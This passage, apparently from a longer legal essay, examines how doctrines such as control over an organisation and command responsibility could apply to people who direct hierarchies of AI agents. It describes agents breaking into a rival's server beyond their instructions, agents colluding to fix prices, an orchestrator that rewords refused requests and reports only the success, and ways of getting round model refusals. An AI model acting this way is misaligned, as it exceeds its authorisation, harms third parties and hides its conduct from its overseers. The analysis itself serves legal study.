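# Criminal responsibility of people who direct hierarchies of AI agents

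## How a person directs many AI agents, and what criminal law needs in order to blame that person

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or other agents. Since about 2025, people have been running agents in hierarchies. A lead agent, the orchestrator, splits a goal into tasks and hands them to worker agents, which take instructions from the orchestrator, not a human. The director is the human who sets the goal or has authority over how the hierarchy runs. If a worker agent breaks into a computer or cheats somebody, prosecutors and courts have to decide whether the director committed a crime.

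Generals, politicians and gang leaders seldom do the killing or stealing themselves, so courts developed doctrines to hold them responsible. Control over an organisation covers leaders whose obedient apparatus carries out their orders. Command responsibility covers superiors who let their subordinates' crimes happen, and joint criminal enterprise covers members of a group with a common criminal plan. Whether any of these doctrines applies to a person whose subordinates are all software is unsettled. The answer depends largely on how such a hierarchy works and on what a prosecutor has to prove in any criminal case.

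### From one goal to many tasks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a typical case in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A user types a question. The orchestrator plans an approach and saves the plan to memory, because the text it can work with is cut off beyond a fixed length. It then creates worker agents, three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and the limits of its task. Each worker searches on its own and sends back what it found. The orchestrator combines the results and, if they fall short, creates more workers. Another agent adds the citations. The user writes a sentence or two at the start and reads the report at the end, and agents do everything in between.

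Information can be lost in both directions between a director and her agents. Anthropic's engineers found that a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage" was vague enough for worker agents to misread. One looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Workers also condense their findings before passing them back up, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that after several handoffs critical details are "often lost or summarized away". This matters to a criminal court because a director who has not read the logs may be telling the truth when she says she never saw the step that broke the law, even though the logs may well contain it.

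The number of agents makes that less likely. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that a single engineer on the team behind Kiro, Amazon's agent software, may have as many as 50 agents running at once. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a developer's own setup. Each project has one orchestrator, which builds nothing itself, opens a separate thread for each piece of work and acts as his main point of contact. For a while he had a coloured mark in each thread's title, so he could see at a glance in the sidebar which threads were ready for his decision, which needed input and which were stuck.

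### The people around the hierarchy

"Director" covers four jobs. The first is giving the goal. The second is designing the hierarchy, which means choosing the model, writing the orchestrator's standing instructions and deciding which tools and passwords the workers can reach. The third is supervising the hierarchy while it runs, with the power to stop it. The fourth is the senior executive's job of approving the project and setting its targets, perhaps without ever seeing a prompt. Groth does all four alone, but in a company they may be split among four people who barely talk to each other.

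The designer is easy to overlook, but there is decent evidence that the design affects what the agents achieve. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 hard mathematics problems to agents built on one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents working independently solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. The experiment measured success at mathematics, not lawbreaking, so it supports only the modest inference that whoever arranges the agents has real influence over what they produce. A designer with that influence may still be unable to foresee the results. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent in its research system changed the workers' behaviour unpredictably.

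When so many people are involved, all of them may escape blame. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, separate those who build and program a robot from those who supervise and use it, and expect a "diffusion of responsibility" among them to be almost impossible to avoid. Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving test car, after which prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver. In an agent hierarchy, the closest person would be whoever typed the goal or happened to be on shift.

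One administrative remedy is to tie each agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions. Companies should do this, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's note on government guidance from January 2026. That would help an investigator find the right person to question, but it wouldn't prove what that person knew or intended, which prosecutors must prove for most serious crimes.

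### An example: the rival's server

Suppose a manager at a logistics company tells an orchestrator with 40 worker agents to beat a rival's prices. The orchestrator sends some workers to collect published tariffs and others to estimate fuel costs. One worker finds a username and password for the rival's server, logs in and copies the price list. The manager receives a summary listing routes on which her company can undercut the rival.

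In version A, the manager asked for the break-in. In version B, she didn't, but the logs had already recorded similar conduct by the workers and she did nothing about it. In version C, there was no warning.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that "buy me new shoes" carries unspoken limits of size and budget, and that agents may follow the literal words and ignore those limits. "Beat the rival's prices" also carries an unspoken limit, which is to use only lawful means. In one of the company's experiments, between three and eight agents sold goods in a simulated market, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings after the researchers removed every direct channel. Nobody had asked the agents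 to fix prices, which would be a crime in many countries if human sales managers did it over a private channel.

### Conduct, causation and the state of mind

A crime needs conduct, which is either an act or a failure to act by someone with a legal duty to act. In versions A and C the manager's conduct is giving the goal. In version B a prosecutor could point to that or to her failure to stop the workers after the earlier episodes, but the failure counts only if she had a duty to intervene. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks liability for failing to act could cover a user who realises that an AI system is causing unlawful results, has a duty to stop it and deliberately leaves it running.

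Where an offence includes a result, the conduct must also have caused it. The manager's goal meets part of this test, because without it no worker would have accessed the rival's server. It is harder to decide whether a later event broke the chain of causation. In English law, another adult's free and informed choice usually breaks it. In R v Kennedy (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had supplied heroin was not guilty of killing the adult who then injected himself with it. PPC Land, reporting on a discussion paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, notes that defendants might argue that AI outputs nobody predicted also break the chain. The manager's lawyer could add that agents take different paths from identical starting points, so the same goal on another day might have produced no login. Against this, some scholars whom Coco cites hold that an AI system's autonomy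 does not break the chain, since humans ultimately define how the system works. That seems the better view for software that nobody would treat as making a free choice in Kennedy's sense. Even if a prosecutor proves causation, though, the next requirement usually decides these cases.

That is the mental element, the state of mind a crime requires (lawyers also call it mens rea). It comes in degrees:

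- **Intent:** the person means to bring the thing about.
- **Knowledge:** she is practically certain that it will happen, whether or not she wants it.
- **Recklessness:** she is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway.
- **Negligence:** she is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person in her place would have noticed it.

Legal systems draw the lines between these mental states in different places. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and it treats a person as intending a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". German law recognises conditional intent, in which a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it, so some conduct that an English lawyer would call reckless is intentional in Germany. Strict liability requires no mental element, not even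 negligence, and legislators mostly keep it for regulatory offences.

Version A is a case of intent, and the only difficulty is proving it. Version B depends on whether the manager read the logs. If she read and understood them, she was aware of the risk, which was serious. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model tend to act alike in the same situation, so when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. A manager who knew this could hardly dismiss an earlier episode as one agent's quirk. If she never opened the logs, she was only negligent, unless she suspected what was in them and deliberately avoided reading them, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge.

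Liability also depends on the wording of the offence. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits a crime by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The description of the conduct fits an agent hierarchy fairly well, but hardly any case other than version A involves the required intent and knowledge. A manager who read the logs and did nothing was reckless, which is not enough for this offence.

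Version C is negligence at most, and on the reasoning of Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*, it may well be negligence. They argue that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about, and that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have already put this kind of harm within what anyone who deploys agents "knows or ought to know". If they are right, fewer real cases will resemble version C as incidents accumulate. However, they rely mostly on civil law authorities, and criminal courts commonly require a more serious lapse than civil courts do. There is also a respectable argument for leaving some of these risks unpunished. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether German law can class the risky activities of socially useful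 systems as permissible, so that nobody is liable when they go wrong.

Philosophers and lawyers call that outcome a responsibility gap, in which a machine has done something wrong and no human meets the conditions for blame. Proposals for closing it mostly lower the level of fault required. Coco discusses punishing negligence in international crimes, where it is generally not enough for a conviction at present. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further, proposing strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge and intent-based offences for those who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The trouble with strict liability is that, in version C, a manager who had taken every reasonable precaution could still be convicted. Gless and Whalen-Bridge lean the other way, preferring strict licensing and compensation for self-learning robots over punishing people merely for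 developing and selling them.

Legal guilt is separate from moral blame and civil liability. A person is legally guilty when the prosecution has proved every element of an offence. Moral blame does not depend on a statute, and many people would blame the manager in version B regardless of what the Computer Misuse Act covers. Civil liability is a duty to pay for harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, find several possible grounds for it in American law, including careless selection of an agent, careless supervision, and liability like an employer's for what the agent did.

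### Why nobody prosecutes the worker agent

No legal system at present treats the worker agent as a defendant, even though it did the logging in. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) traces many of the legal difficulties with AI to AI systems' lack of legal personality, meaning that they cannot bear rights and duties of their own. The commission calls granting them legal personality a potentially radical option and suspects that current systems are not advanced enough to warrant it.

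Coco gives a more basic reason than legal status. Every existing form of criminal responsibility requires some mental element, and most scholars think an AI system lacks the awareness that intent or recklessness involves. It is also unclear what punishing an AI system would amount to. A minority of scholars reply that these systems may eventually become independent enough to bear responsibility themselves. Courts do convict companies, which have no minds either. But the rules for companies, as *Operational Agency* points out, still presuppose a guilty human whose intent the court attributes to the company, and there is no such human in version C.

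### Why leaders need rules of their own

Definitions of crimes mostly describe the person who kills, takes the property or gains access to the data. A leader typically does none of these things, and the follower's free choice comes between the leader's words and the harm, as the choice to inject did in Kennedy. Under those definitions alone, courts could convict a gunman but would struggle to convict the person who sent him. Legal systems therefore add modes of liability, which are rules that define the ways a person can take part in a crime.

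The modes of liability also distinguish degrees of responsibility. A direct perpetrator commits the crime personally, including by means of a tool. An indirect perpetrator commits it through another person whom he or she controls, who may be an innocent agent, such as a courier who doesn't know the parcel contains poison. Others are liable for ordering, encouraging or helping with someone else's crime, or for failing to prevent it. Calling a leader a perpetrator marks the leader as one of those most responsible, which is partly why lawyers argue so hard over these labels even though different ones can lead to the same punishment.

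The manager's role in version A is fairly easy to label. One might call the worker agent an innocent agent and the manager an indirect perpetrator, as several scholars have suggested for AI systems. Coco objects that software is not a person and so cannot be the other person through whom she acts: "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." On this view she is a direct perpetrator, much as if she had typed the password herself. He concedes that the choice of label makes little difference, because she counts as a perpetrator either way.

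A rule for leaders would be most useful in Version B, but the lack of a human worker also makes it hardest to apply there. Helping with a crime, or failing to prevent one, ordinarily presupposes that somebody else committed it. A human employee who logged into the rival's server would have committed a crime. The worker agent has no mental element, so it has committed no crime that the manager could have assisted or tolerated. Perpetration through another person avoids part of this problem, since the Rome Statute applies it "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". But the provision still refers to a person, and it still requires the leader's own guilty state of mind.

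## East Germany's leaders and the border killings: control over an organisation

In the 1990s German courts tried former leaders of East Germany for killings at the border with West Germany. Border troops had fired the shots and laid the mines, and the courts held that the guards could themselves be guilty of homicide. The courts still convicted the leaders as perpetrators, under the doctrine of control over an organisation. A person who types a goal and leaves the rest to a hierarchy of AI agents looks much like such a leader, so a prosecutor might well try this doctrine first.

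### The killings and the chain of command

About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. In August 1961 the government closed the border. It built the Berlin Wall, and elsewhere along the border laid mines and installed devices that fired automatically. Prosecutors later counted 264 deaths and one working group counted 938, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

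The border guards' orders came down a chain of command that began with the National Defence Council, a body of about fourteen senior party members that met roughly twice a year. Erich Honecker, who led both the party and the state, chaired it from 1971. The defence minister based his annual order on the council's decisions, regimental commanders turned that order into instructions, and the guards learned that they had to stop every crossing. The council had already decided in 1962 that guards should arrest people who crossed the border or, if necessary, "annihilate" them.

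Three members of the council stood trial together. Heinz Kessler had been defence minister from 1985, Fritz Streletz had been a deputy minister and the council's secretary, and Hans Albrecht had run the party in a border district. The charges covered seven people who died trying to leave between 1971 and 1989. Mines killed five and guards shot the other two. One of those two, Michael-Horst Schmidt, was 20 when guards shot him in the back in December 1984 as he climbed the Berlin Wall with a ladder. Nobody treated him for two hours, and he bled to death. The guards received a commendation and a complaint about how much ammunition they had used.

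None of the three leaders had fired a shot, but they knew what the organisation they ran was doing at the border. The details here come from BGH (1994), the judgment of Germany's highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH). In December 1971 Kessler and Streletz attended a meeting about a new fragmentation mine. A paper for the meeting reported that 75% of the wild animals hit in trials had suffered fatal injuries. Kessler asked whether the mine could fire hard rubber balls instead, but Honecker decided to leave it unchanged. The defence minister regularly told the council about people hurt at the border. From 1976 the annual orders left out the word "annihilate", but the council's members didn't intend to change the practice, and it stayed the same.

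### From instigators to perpetrators

In September 1993 the trial court in Berlin convicted Kessler and Streletz of instigation, which means deliberately getting somebody else to commit a crime, rather than of committing the killings themselves. It sentenced Kessler to seven and a half years and Streletz to five and a half. It convicted Albrecht only of assisting. The judges thought the leaders lacked control because the soldier at the border ultimately decided whether and how to shoot, and officers could even have switched off the mines.

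Prosecutors appealed, and on 26 July 1994 the BGH ruled that all three were indirect perpetrators. Section 25 of the German criminal code covers anyone who commits an offence "through another", and its drafters had deliberately left open whether that other person could be fully guilty too. The judges said that if the person who acts is under no mistake and fully responsible, whoever stands behind him is usually not a perpetrator. But they made an exception for organisations in which a leader's contribution sets off regular procedures and so leads almost automatically to the crime. The leader must know this and take advantage of it, especially of the subordinate's unconditional readiness to carry out the offence. He must also want the result as the product of his own action.

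The council's members met this test. The basic orders for the border depended on their decisions, they knew that the troops carried out the orders, and they had seen the reports of casualties. The soldiers acted in a military hierarchy that fixed their role, and it made no difference whether a particular soldier acted in good or bad faith.

The new label made no practical difference for Kessler and Streletz, because German law punishes instigators within the same range as perpetrators. But Albrecht's sentence for the killings rose from three and a half years to five, the minimum for a perpetrator, and his total, which included an earlier conviction, came to five years and one month. The choice of label can therefore affect punishment, at least where the alternative is assistance.

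Kessler and Streletz left prison after serving about two-thirds of their terms. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint that Germany had punished them for acts that were not crimes at the time. By then the German judges had extended the 1994 ruling to an order to shoot that was only implied (BGH, 1996) and followed it in a case about members of the Politburo, the ruling party's top committee (BGH, 1999).

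### Roxin's theory

Claus Roxin, a German criminal lawyer, had published the idea thirty years earlier, in 1963, after a leading law journal turned the article down. As *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963* (Czisnik 2021) explains, he was reacting to West German courts, which tended to treat as the perpetrator whoever wanted the crime as his own. On that theory they convicted many Nazi killers only of assisting Hitler and a few others. In 1962 the BGH even treated Bohdan Staschynskij, a Soviet agent who had killed two exiled politicians with a poison pistol, as a mere assistant. Another scholar, Jürgen Baumann, complained that the courts were ascribing the Nazi crimes to one perpetrator and 60 million helpers.

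Roxin thought that an interest in the outcome was a poor test, since instigators and assistants usually want the crime to happen too. He asked instead who controls the course of events. Scholars at the time recognised two ways of controlling events through other people: deceiving them and coercing them. Neither fitted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and had just stood trial in Jerusalem. Eichmann could rely on his subordinates without deceiving or coercing each of them. Roxin therefore proposed a third way, control through an organisation, which German textbook accounts such as Koch (2008) now list beside the other two.

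The leader must have command authority, a position from which he can give orders to subordinates, and must use it to have crimes committed. It doesn't matter whether he is following orders himself. Eichmann was, and he was still a perpetrator with regard to everybody below him.

The organisation must also have detached itself from the law. Roxin had in mind a state apparatus that no longer respects its own legal order and whose members act for the leadership, not on their own account. His later wording is a little wider and requires only that the organisation has detached itself from the law in the area of its criminal activity.

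Roxin's theory depends mainly on fungibility, the replaceability of subordinates. An ordinary instigator relies on another person's decision to commit the crime, but the head of an apparatus does not, because if one subordinate refuses, another takes his place. Roxin added that this does not excuse the subordinate who obeys. Eichmann's lawyer had argued that the crimes would have happened anyway, and Roxin replied that a person who commits a crime stays responsible even if somebody else would have committed it in his place.

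Roxin later added another element, the executors' heightened readiness to act. Pressure, ambition, habit or belief can make people inside such an apparatus more willing to commit its crimes than they would be outside it.

The BGH's version differs from Roxin's in ways that matter for AI agents. The court's test relies on regular procedures and the subordinate's readiness, and the judges mention fungibility only when summarising scholars' views. They also did not require the organisation to be detached from the law, and suggested that the doctrine could cover mafia-like groups and ordinary businesses. *Der ökonomische Täterbegriff* points out that even Roxin rejects the extension to businesses, because a company generally operates within the law.

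### Can a guilty person be somebody else's tool?

Critics of the doctrine hold that a person who knowingly and freely commits a crime cannot also be another person's instrument. German lawyers call this the responsibility principle. Its strictest supporters would convict the leaders as co-perpetrators or instigators. This may make little difference to their punishment, since German law already allows courts to punish an instigator like a perpetrator. *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*, a set of lecture notes, argues for this reason that courts need not treat the leader as a second perpetrator behind the first in related cases, where the leader hides from the executor how much damage the crime will do.

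The BGH replied that control is a matter of fact. Lawyers readily call someone an indirect perpetrator for using a confused or mentally ill person to commit a crime, even though such a person may well do something unexpected. The head of a disciplined army often has more control over the outcome. The judges added that responsibility frequently grows with distance from the scene, and that calling such leaders anything less than perpetrators would understate their part. Czisnik quotes the criminologist Herbert Jäger on why this distance is dangerous. A leader's inhibitions weaken as his influence grows, because he only has to sign a paper or press a button.

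The reply works if subordinates obey almost automatically. That is a factual claim, and the trial judges in Berlin had concluded about the same border that the soldier decided whether to shoot. How well the doctrine applies therefore depends on the evidence about how the particular organisation behaves.

In 2008, pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court adopted Roxin's theory in the case of Germain Katanga, whom prosecutors accused of leading a Congolese militia in an attack on a village in 2003. Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international case law, reproduces the key passages. The judges required a hierarchy with enough subordinates that if one did not carry out an order, another would, so that each was "a mere gear in a giant machine". They also accepted that, instead of relying on replaceable subordinates, a leader might secure automatic obedience through strict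 and violent training, for example by abducting children and teaching them to kill.

In 2014 the trial judges again treated replaceability as central. They wrote that an organisation obeys automatically "at least on account of the interchangeability" of those who might carry out the crime. They also required that the leader steer the organisation towards the crime without leaving a subordinate free to decide whether to commit it. They were not satisfied that Katanga's militia worked this way, and they convicted him as an accessory.

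### Software in the soldiers' place

A border guard who decided to shoot would ordinarily be the perpetrator, and the leader an instigator. The doctrine of control over an organisation was developed to justify treating both as perpetrators. In a hierarchy made up entirely of AI agents, there is no human below the director whose guilt could make her a lesser participant.

In five of the seven deaths, no soldier chose the victim or the moment, because the refugee set off a mine himself. The BGH still attributed the deaths to the leaders through the officers who gave the orders and the soldiers who laid the mines. If Kessler had laid a mine himself, the court would not have needed a theory of organisations to call him a killer. A director who sets AI agents on a target, meaning the harm to happen, is closer to someone who lays a mine than to Kessler, who acted through other people.

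*„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme* (Teichmann 2026) reaches this conclusion for German law in the case of automated scripts and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under an attacker's remote control. Teichmann argues that "another" in section 25 means another human being, and that the German constitution forbids courts to extend a criminal statute by analogy. In his view, the hijacked computers are therefore tools, and the attacker who sends the command is a direct perpetrator, even from far away. He notes that the doctrine of control over an organisation is controversial, and would confine it to organisations of people. A program isn't an organisation in the BGH's sense, even if it is regular in that it runs the same way every time.

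Part of this fits agents less well than botnets. A bot carries out commands and decides nothing, as Teichmann says, whereas an orchestrator may choose methods its director never thought of. Still, the argument from the wording of section 25 doesn't depend on how sophisticated the tool is, and Teichmann takes the same position on attack software that picks its own targets. The tool's sophistication does affect how much of the result its user intended. Teichmann separates control before launch, when the attacker sets up the process, from control afterwards, when he can still adjust or stop it. An attacker who gives up all control after launch remains a direct perpetrator, but a court then has to examine more closely whether the consequences he didn't plan fall within his intent and the risk he created.

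Coco reads Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute the same way. His example is a military specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike civilians, which he compares to personally pulling a trigger. He lists Abbott and Sarch, Ohlin, Sassòli and Winter among those who instead treat an AI system as an innocent agent or a similar instrument. Their view has some appeal, since an AI system is no guiltier than a deceived courier, but it requires a court to read "person" as including software.

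In German law, whether AI agents count as tools or as innocent intermediaries could decide when an attempt begins. Suppose a manager orders her agents to delete a rival's files, and the police arrive before any agent has connected to the rival's network. Teichmann points out that if the agents are intermediaries, it is tempting to date the attempt from the moment she releases them. If they are tools, he would ask how close the danger is, for instance whether the harmful code has started to run. On that approach, she may not yet have attempted anything.

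The doctrine still applies wherever people remain in the chain. Teichmann mentions ransomware businesses, in which interchangeable human operators carry out the attacks while a central group controls the encryption keys and the payments. If each operator also ran a team of agents, the people at the centre could still be perpetrators behind guilty perpetrators. If agents tricked or recruited people, there would also be a human intermediary between the director and the harm. As organisations replace human operators with agents, though, the doctrine will apply less often, and the person at the top will look more like somebody using a tool.

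### Do the elements fit agents?

A legislature could extend the doctrine to cover software, and judges might use its reasoning when they ask how much control a director had. Either use would require the doctrine's elements to make sense for AI agents.

The requirement of command authority carries over to hierarchies of AI agents. The orchestrator is roughly where Eichmann was in the chain of command, taking orders from above and giving orders to those below, but unlike him it can't be guilty of anything. If one person designs the hierarchy and another types the goal, both have some command authority, and the doctrine would apply to whichever of them used it for a crime.

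Avoiding explicit wording wouldn't necessarily protect a director from liability. East Germany's leaders stopped writing "annihilate", but the BGH still held them responsible, and by 1996 it had accepted that an order to shoot could be implied. A manager who writes "get me their unpublished price list, I don't care how" has arguably ordered a break-in. The courts had to look at the guards' training, political instruction and daily service to find out what the border orders really meant. For agents, much of the equivalent evidence would be prompts and standing instructions, which a company is likely to have on file.

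Detachment from the law is harder to apply to AI agents. Agents that work for a criminal gang belong to an organisation of the kind Roxin described. Agents that work for a logistics company don't, and a single break-in wouldn't change that, though a permanent hacking department might. Detachment could also mean that the law doesn't restrain the agents themselves. It restrains them only indirectly, to the extent that developers have trained their models to refuse unlawful requests. The BGH asked whether the leader knew that the law would be no obstacle when the subordinate decided whether to act. A director who picks a model because somebody has removed its safeguards knows that the law will be no obstacle to the agents running on it.

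Readiness to act can come from training. The Katanga judges accepted that training could produce automatic obedience, and developers train models to follow instructions. But a militia leader trains his own recruits to commit crimes, while most directors rent a model that another company has trained, partly to refuse criminal requests. The parallel is closest for somebody who retrains a model to remove its refusals, because he has prepared his subordinates for crime much as the militia leader did, though without the cruelty.

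### If one copy refuses, will the next one obey?

Fungibility seems to be the element that AI agents satisfy best, because an orchestrator can create a new worker in moments, and no army has replacements on that scale. But fungibility also requires the replacement to do what the original subordinate refused to do.

To illustrate what "almost automatically" means, suppose each soldier independently refuses a criminal order with probability 0.2. If one refuses, the commander asks another, up to four in total. The order fails only if all four refuse, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625.

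Suppose four copies of one AI model take the soldiers' place and receive the same instruction, and whatever makes one copy refuse makes the others refuse too. The three replacements then don't make the order any more likely to be carried out, and it fails with probability 0.2.

Real agents will mostly fall between these extremes. A simple model is that the four copies in effect make a single shared decision with probability *c* and otherwise decide independently. The order then fails with probability 0.2*c* + 0.0016(1 − *c*).

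| How often the four decisions coincide (*c*) | Chance that all four refuse |
|---|---|
| Never (0) | 0.0016 |
| One time in ten (0.1) | 0.0214 |
| Half the time (0.5) | 0.1008 |
| Always (1) | 0.2 |

If the decisions coincide even one time in ten, the order fails about 13 times as often as it would with independent soldiers. The refusal rate of 0.2 is only an illustration, since measured rates vary with the model and the request. Soldiers aren't perfectly independent either. They talk to each other, and sometimes a whole unit mutinies.

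A director also has ways round a refusal that a commander lacks. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may succeed the second time. She can also reword the request or switch to another company's model. If both models refuse a fifth of the time, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both refuse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If refusals of different wordings were as independent as refusals by different soldiers, trying four wordings would bring the chance of failure back down to 0.0016. Agents can therefore be fungible, but this depends on varying the request or the model, and hardly at all on adding identical agents.

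A director who reads a refusal, rewords her request and tries again leaves good evidence that she knew what she was asking for. If the orchestrator rewords the request on its own and reports only the success, that evidence is missing.

The overlap that makes copies refuse together also makes them err together. Suppose each of 40 workers has a 5% chance of misreading a lawful goal as permission to use a password it has found. If the workers err independently, the chance that at least one misreads the goal is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), and on average two will. If their errors coincide completely, there is a 95% chance that none misreads it and a 5% chance that all 40 do.

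A director can hardly blame 40 identical break-ins on one faulty agent, as a commander can sometimes blame a crime on one bad soldier. But she may have had no small early incident to warn her. Agents may also behave identically because they share a fault, which is different from obedience. Roxin's doctrine holds a leader responsible for what subordinates do as organs of the leadership, so a prosecutor could not use it against a director whose 40 agents all misread a lawful instruction.

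### The manager who ordered the break-in

In version A of the logistics example, the manager asked for the break-in. If a prosecutor charged her on the basis of control over an organisation, her lawyer would have three good replies. Her company isn't detached from the law, her 40 workers may be interchangeable only in the limited sense just described, and none of them is "another" person.

The prosecutor would gain nothing by taking on these arguments. The defendant is a direct perpetrator on Teichmann's reasoning, as on Coco's. In England, the Computer Misuse Act already covers what she did, so the prosecutor hardly needs a mode of liability.

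The possibility that the agents might have refused doesn't help the manager's defence. Control over a human organisation requires something close to automatic obedience, because the law must explain why a subordinate's free choice doesn't displace the leader's responsibility. The law has no such requirement for tools. An agent that refuses one request in five is still the manager's instrument when it complies, just as a pistol that jams one time in five is still the gunman's weapon when it fires. The fungibility figures therefore matter very little if a court treats agents as tools, though they would matter a great deal if it treated them as subordinates.

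Her responsibility still has limits. If the worker also wiped the rival's backups, which she neither ordered nor expected, her intent to copy a price list wouldn't automatically cover the damage. Following Teichmann, a German court would ask whether she at least accepted that such damage might occur, and whether it was part of the danger she had created or an unusual turn of events.

If the manager had only been passing on an instruction from her own chief executive, there would be a guilty human subordinate, and the question would again be whether the man above her was an instigator or an indirect perpetrator. Roxin would probably call him an instigator, because he runs a lawful company and a single manager is not interchangeable. Under the BGH's wider version of the theory, he might be an indirect perpetrator if managers at that company routinely carried out such instructions and he knew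 it.

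## The Bemba case: command responsibility and the tests of control and knowledge

Unlike control over an organisation, command responsibility doesn't require an order. The prosecutor must prove only that a superior could have prevented or punished the crimes, knew or ought to have known about them, and did too little. Many directors of AI agents will resemble this superior more than East Germany's leaders, since most of them will never order a crime. In the best-known modern case, the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba was convicted, then acquitted two years later by three judges to two.

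### Bemba's troops in the Central African Republic

In October 2002 rebels entered Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, and President Ange-Félix Patassé asked Bemba for help. Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a party with its own army in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. He sent roughly 1,500 soldiers over the border. Over the next four and a half months, some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians. *Trial Judgment in the Case of the Prosecutor V. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (Scozia) reprints the main findings of the judges who tried Bemba at the International Criminal Court (ICC). The judges found that most of the crimes took place where the MLC was the only armed group, and that soldiers stole partly to make up for poor pay and rations.

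Bemba ran the operation mainly from Congo. He chose the units, spoke directly to commanders in the field, received detailed reports, controlled the money, and could bring the troops home. He generally left tactics to others.

In response to reports of crimes, Bemba publicly warned his troops not to mistreat civilians, set up two commissions of inquiry, sent a mission to the town of Sibut, and had seven low-ranking soldiers tried for stealing goods of little value. The trial judges called this "a grossly inadequate response". They thought he could have trained and supervised the soldiers properly, investigated seriously, given clearer orders, removed offenders, kept the troops away from civilians and shared information with the local authorities. In March 2016 they convicted him of murder, rape and pillage, the court's first conviction based on command responsibility, and later sentenced him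 to 18 years in prison.

### The acquittal

The appeal judges reversed the conviction in June 2018. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority first removed every crime it considered outside the charges, which left one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It then found seven errors in the trial judges' conclusion that Bemba had failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" with respect to these crimes.

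The majority's most discussed criticism of the trial judges is that they did not properly appreciate how hard it was for Bemba, as a "remote commander", to investigate in a foreign country, where his army depended on the cooperation of local authorities. The majority also thought that they had overlooked his claim that he had written to those authorities about the allegations, and that they had wrongly held his wish to protect his army's reputation against him, since an inquiry set up for that reason can still be a good one. In its view, they had blamed him for the thin results of investigations that he had started but did not conduct, without explaining what more he should have done to empower his officers to investigate. They had also judged his response against far more crimes than the prosecution had proved, and had relied on his failure to move troops away from civilians, although nobody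 had told him that he would have to answer for it.

These points rested on a fairly lenient view of commanders' duties. The majority accepted that a commander may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of possible measures and choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. A court must identify concretely what he should have done at the time, and cannot just compare the crimes with a list of things he might have done.

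The two dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have upheld the conviction. They pointed out that Bemba had not named any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. They also objected to the majority's standard for reviewing the evidence. Appeal judges at the court had until then deferred to the trial judges' reasonable findings, but the majority overturned any finding that could reasonably be doubted. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* argues that a commander's motives can help a court assess the measures he took, and that the majority did not address several problems about remote commanders, but it also finds serious faults in the trial judges' analysis.

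The majority's reasoning is weakest on rape. Most of the remaining crimes were rapes, and according to the trial judges neither commission had pursued rape allegations. The majority never asked whether Bemba's measures were adequate for each kind of crime. It also had concerns about the findings on his control and knowledge but didn't decide either issue, so the trial judges' account of those two elements is still useful even though their verdict was overturned.

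### From Yamashita to Article 28

The modern doctrine of command responsibility began with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general who commanded in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control troops who killed thousands of civilians. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani regards the case as the turning point at which commanders became answerable for what they failed to prevent as well as for what they ordered. The case has troubled lawyers because it was unclear how much Yamashita knew or could have done. When the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had wrecked Yamashita's communications and that prosecutors had then blamed the general for losing control.

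Half a century later, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set firmer limits on the doctrine in the Čelebići case, named after a prison camp in Bosnia where guards had killed and tortured detainees. In 1998 it convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, without requiring proof that he had been formally appointed. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had influence in the area but no command over the guards. Coco traces both the usual list of elements and the current definition of control to this case.

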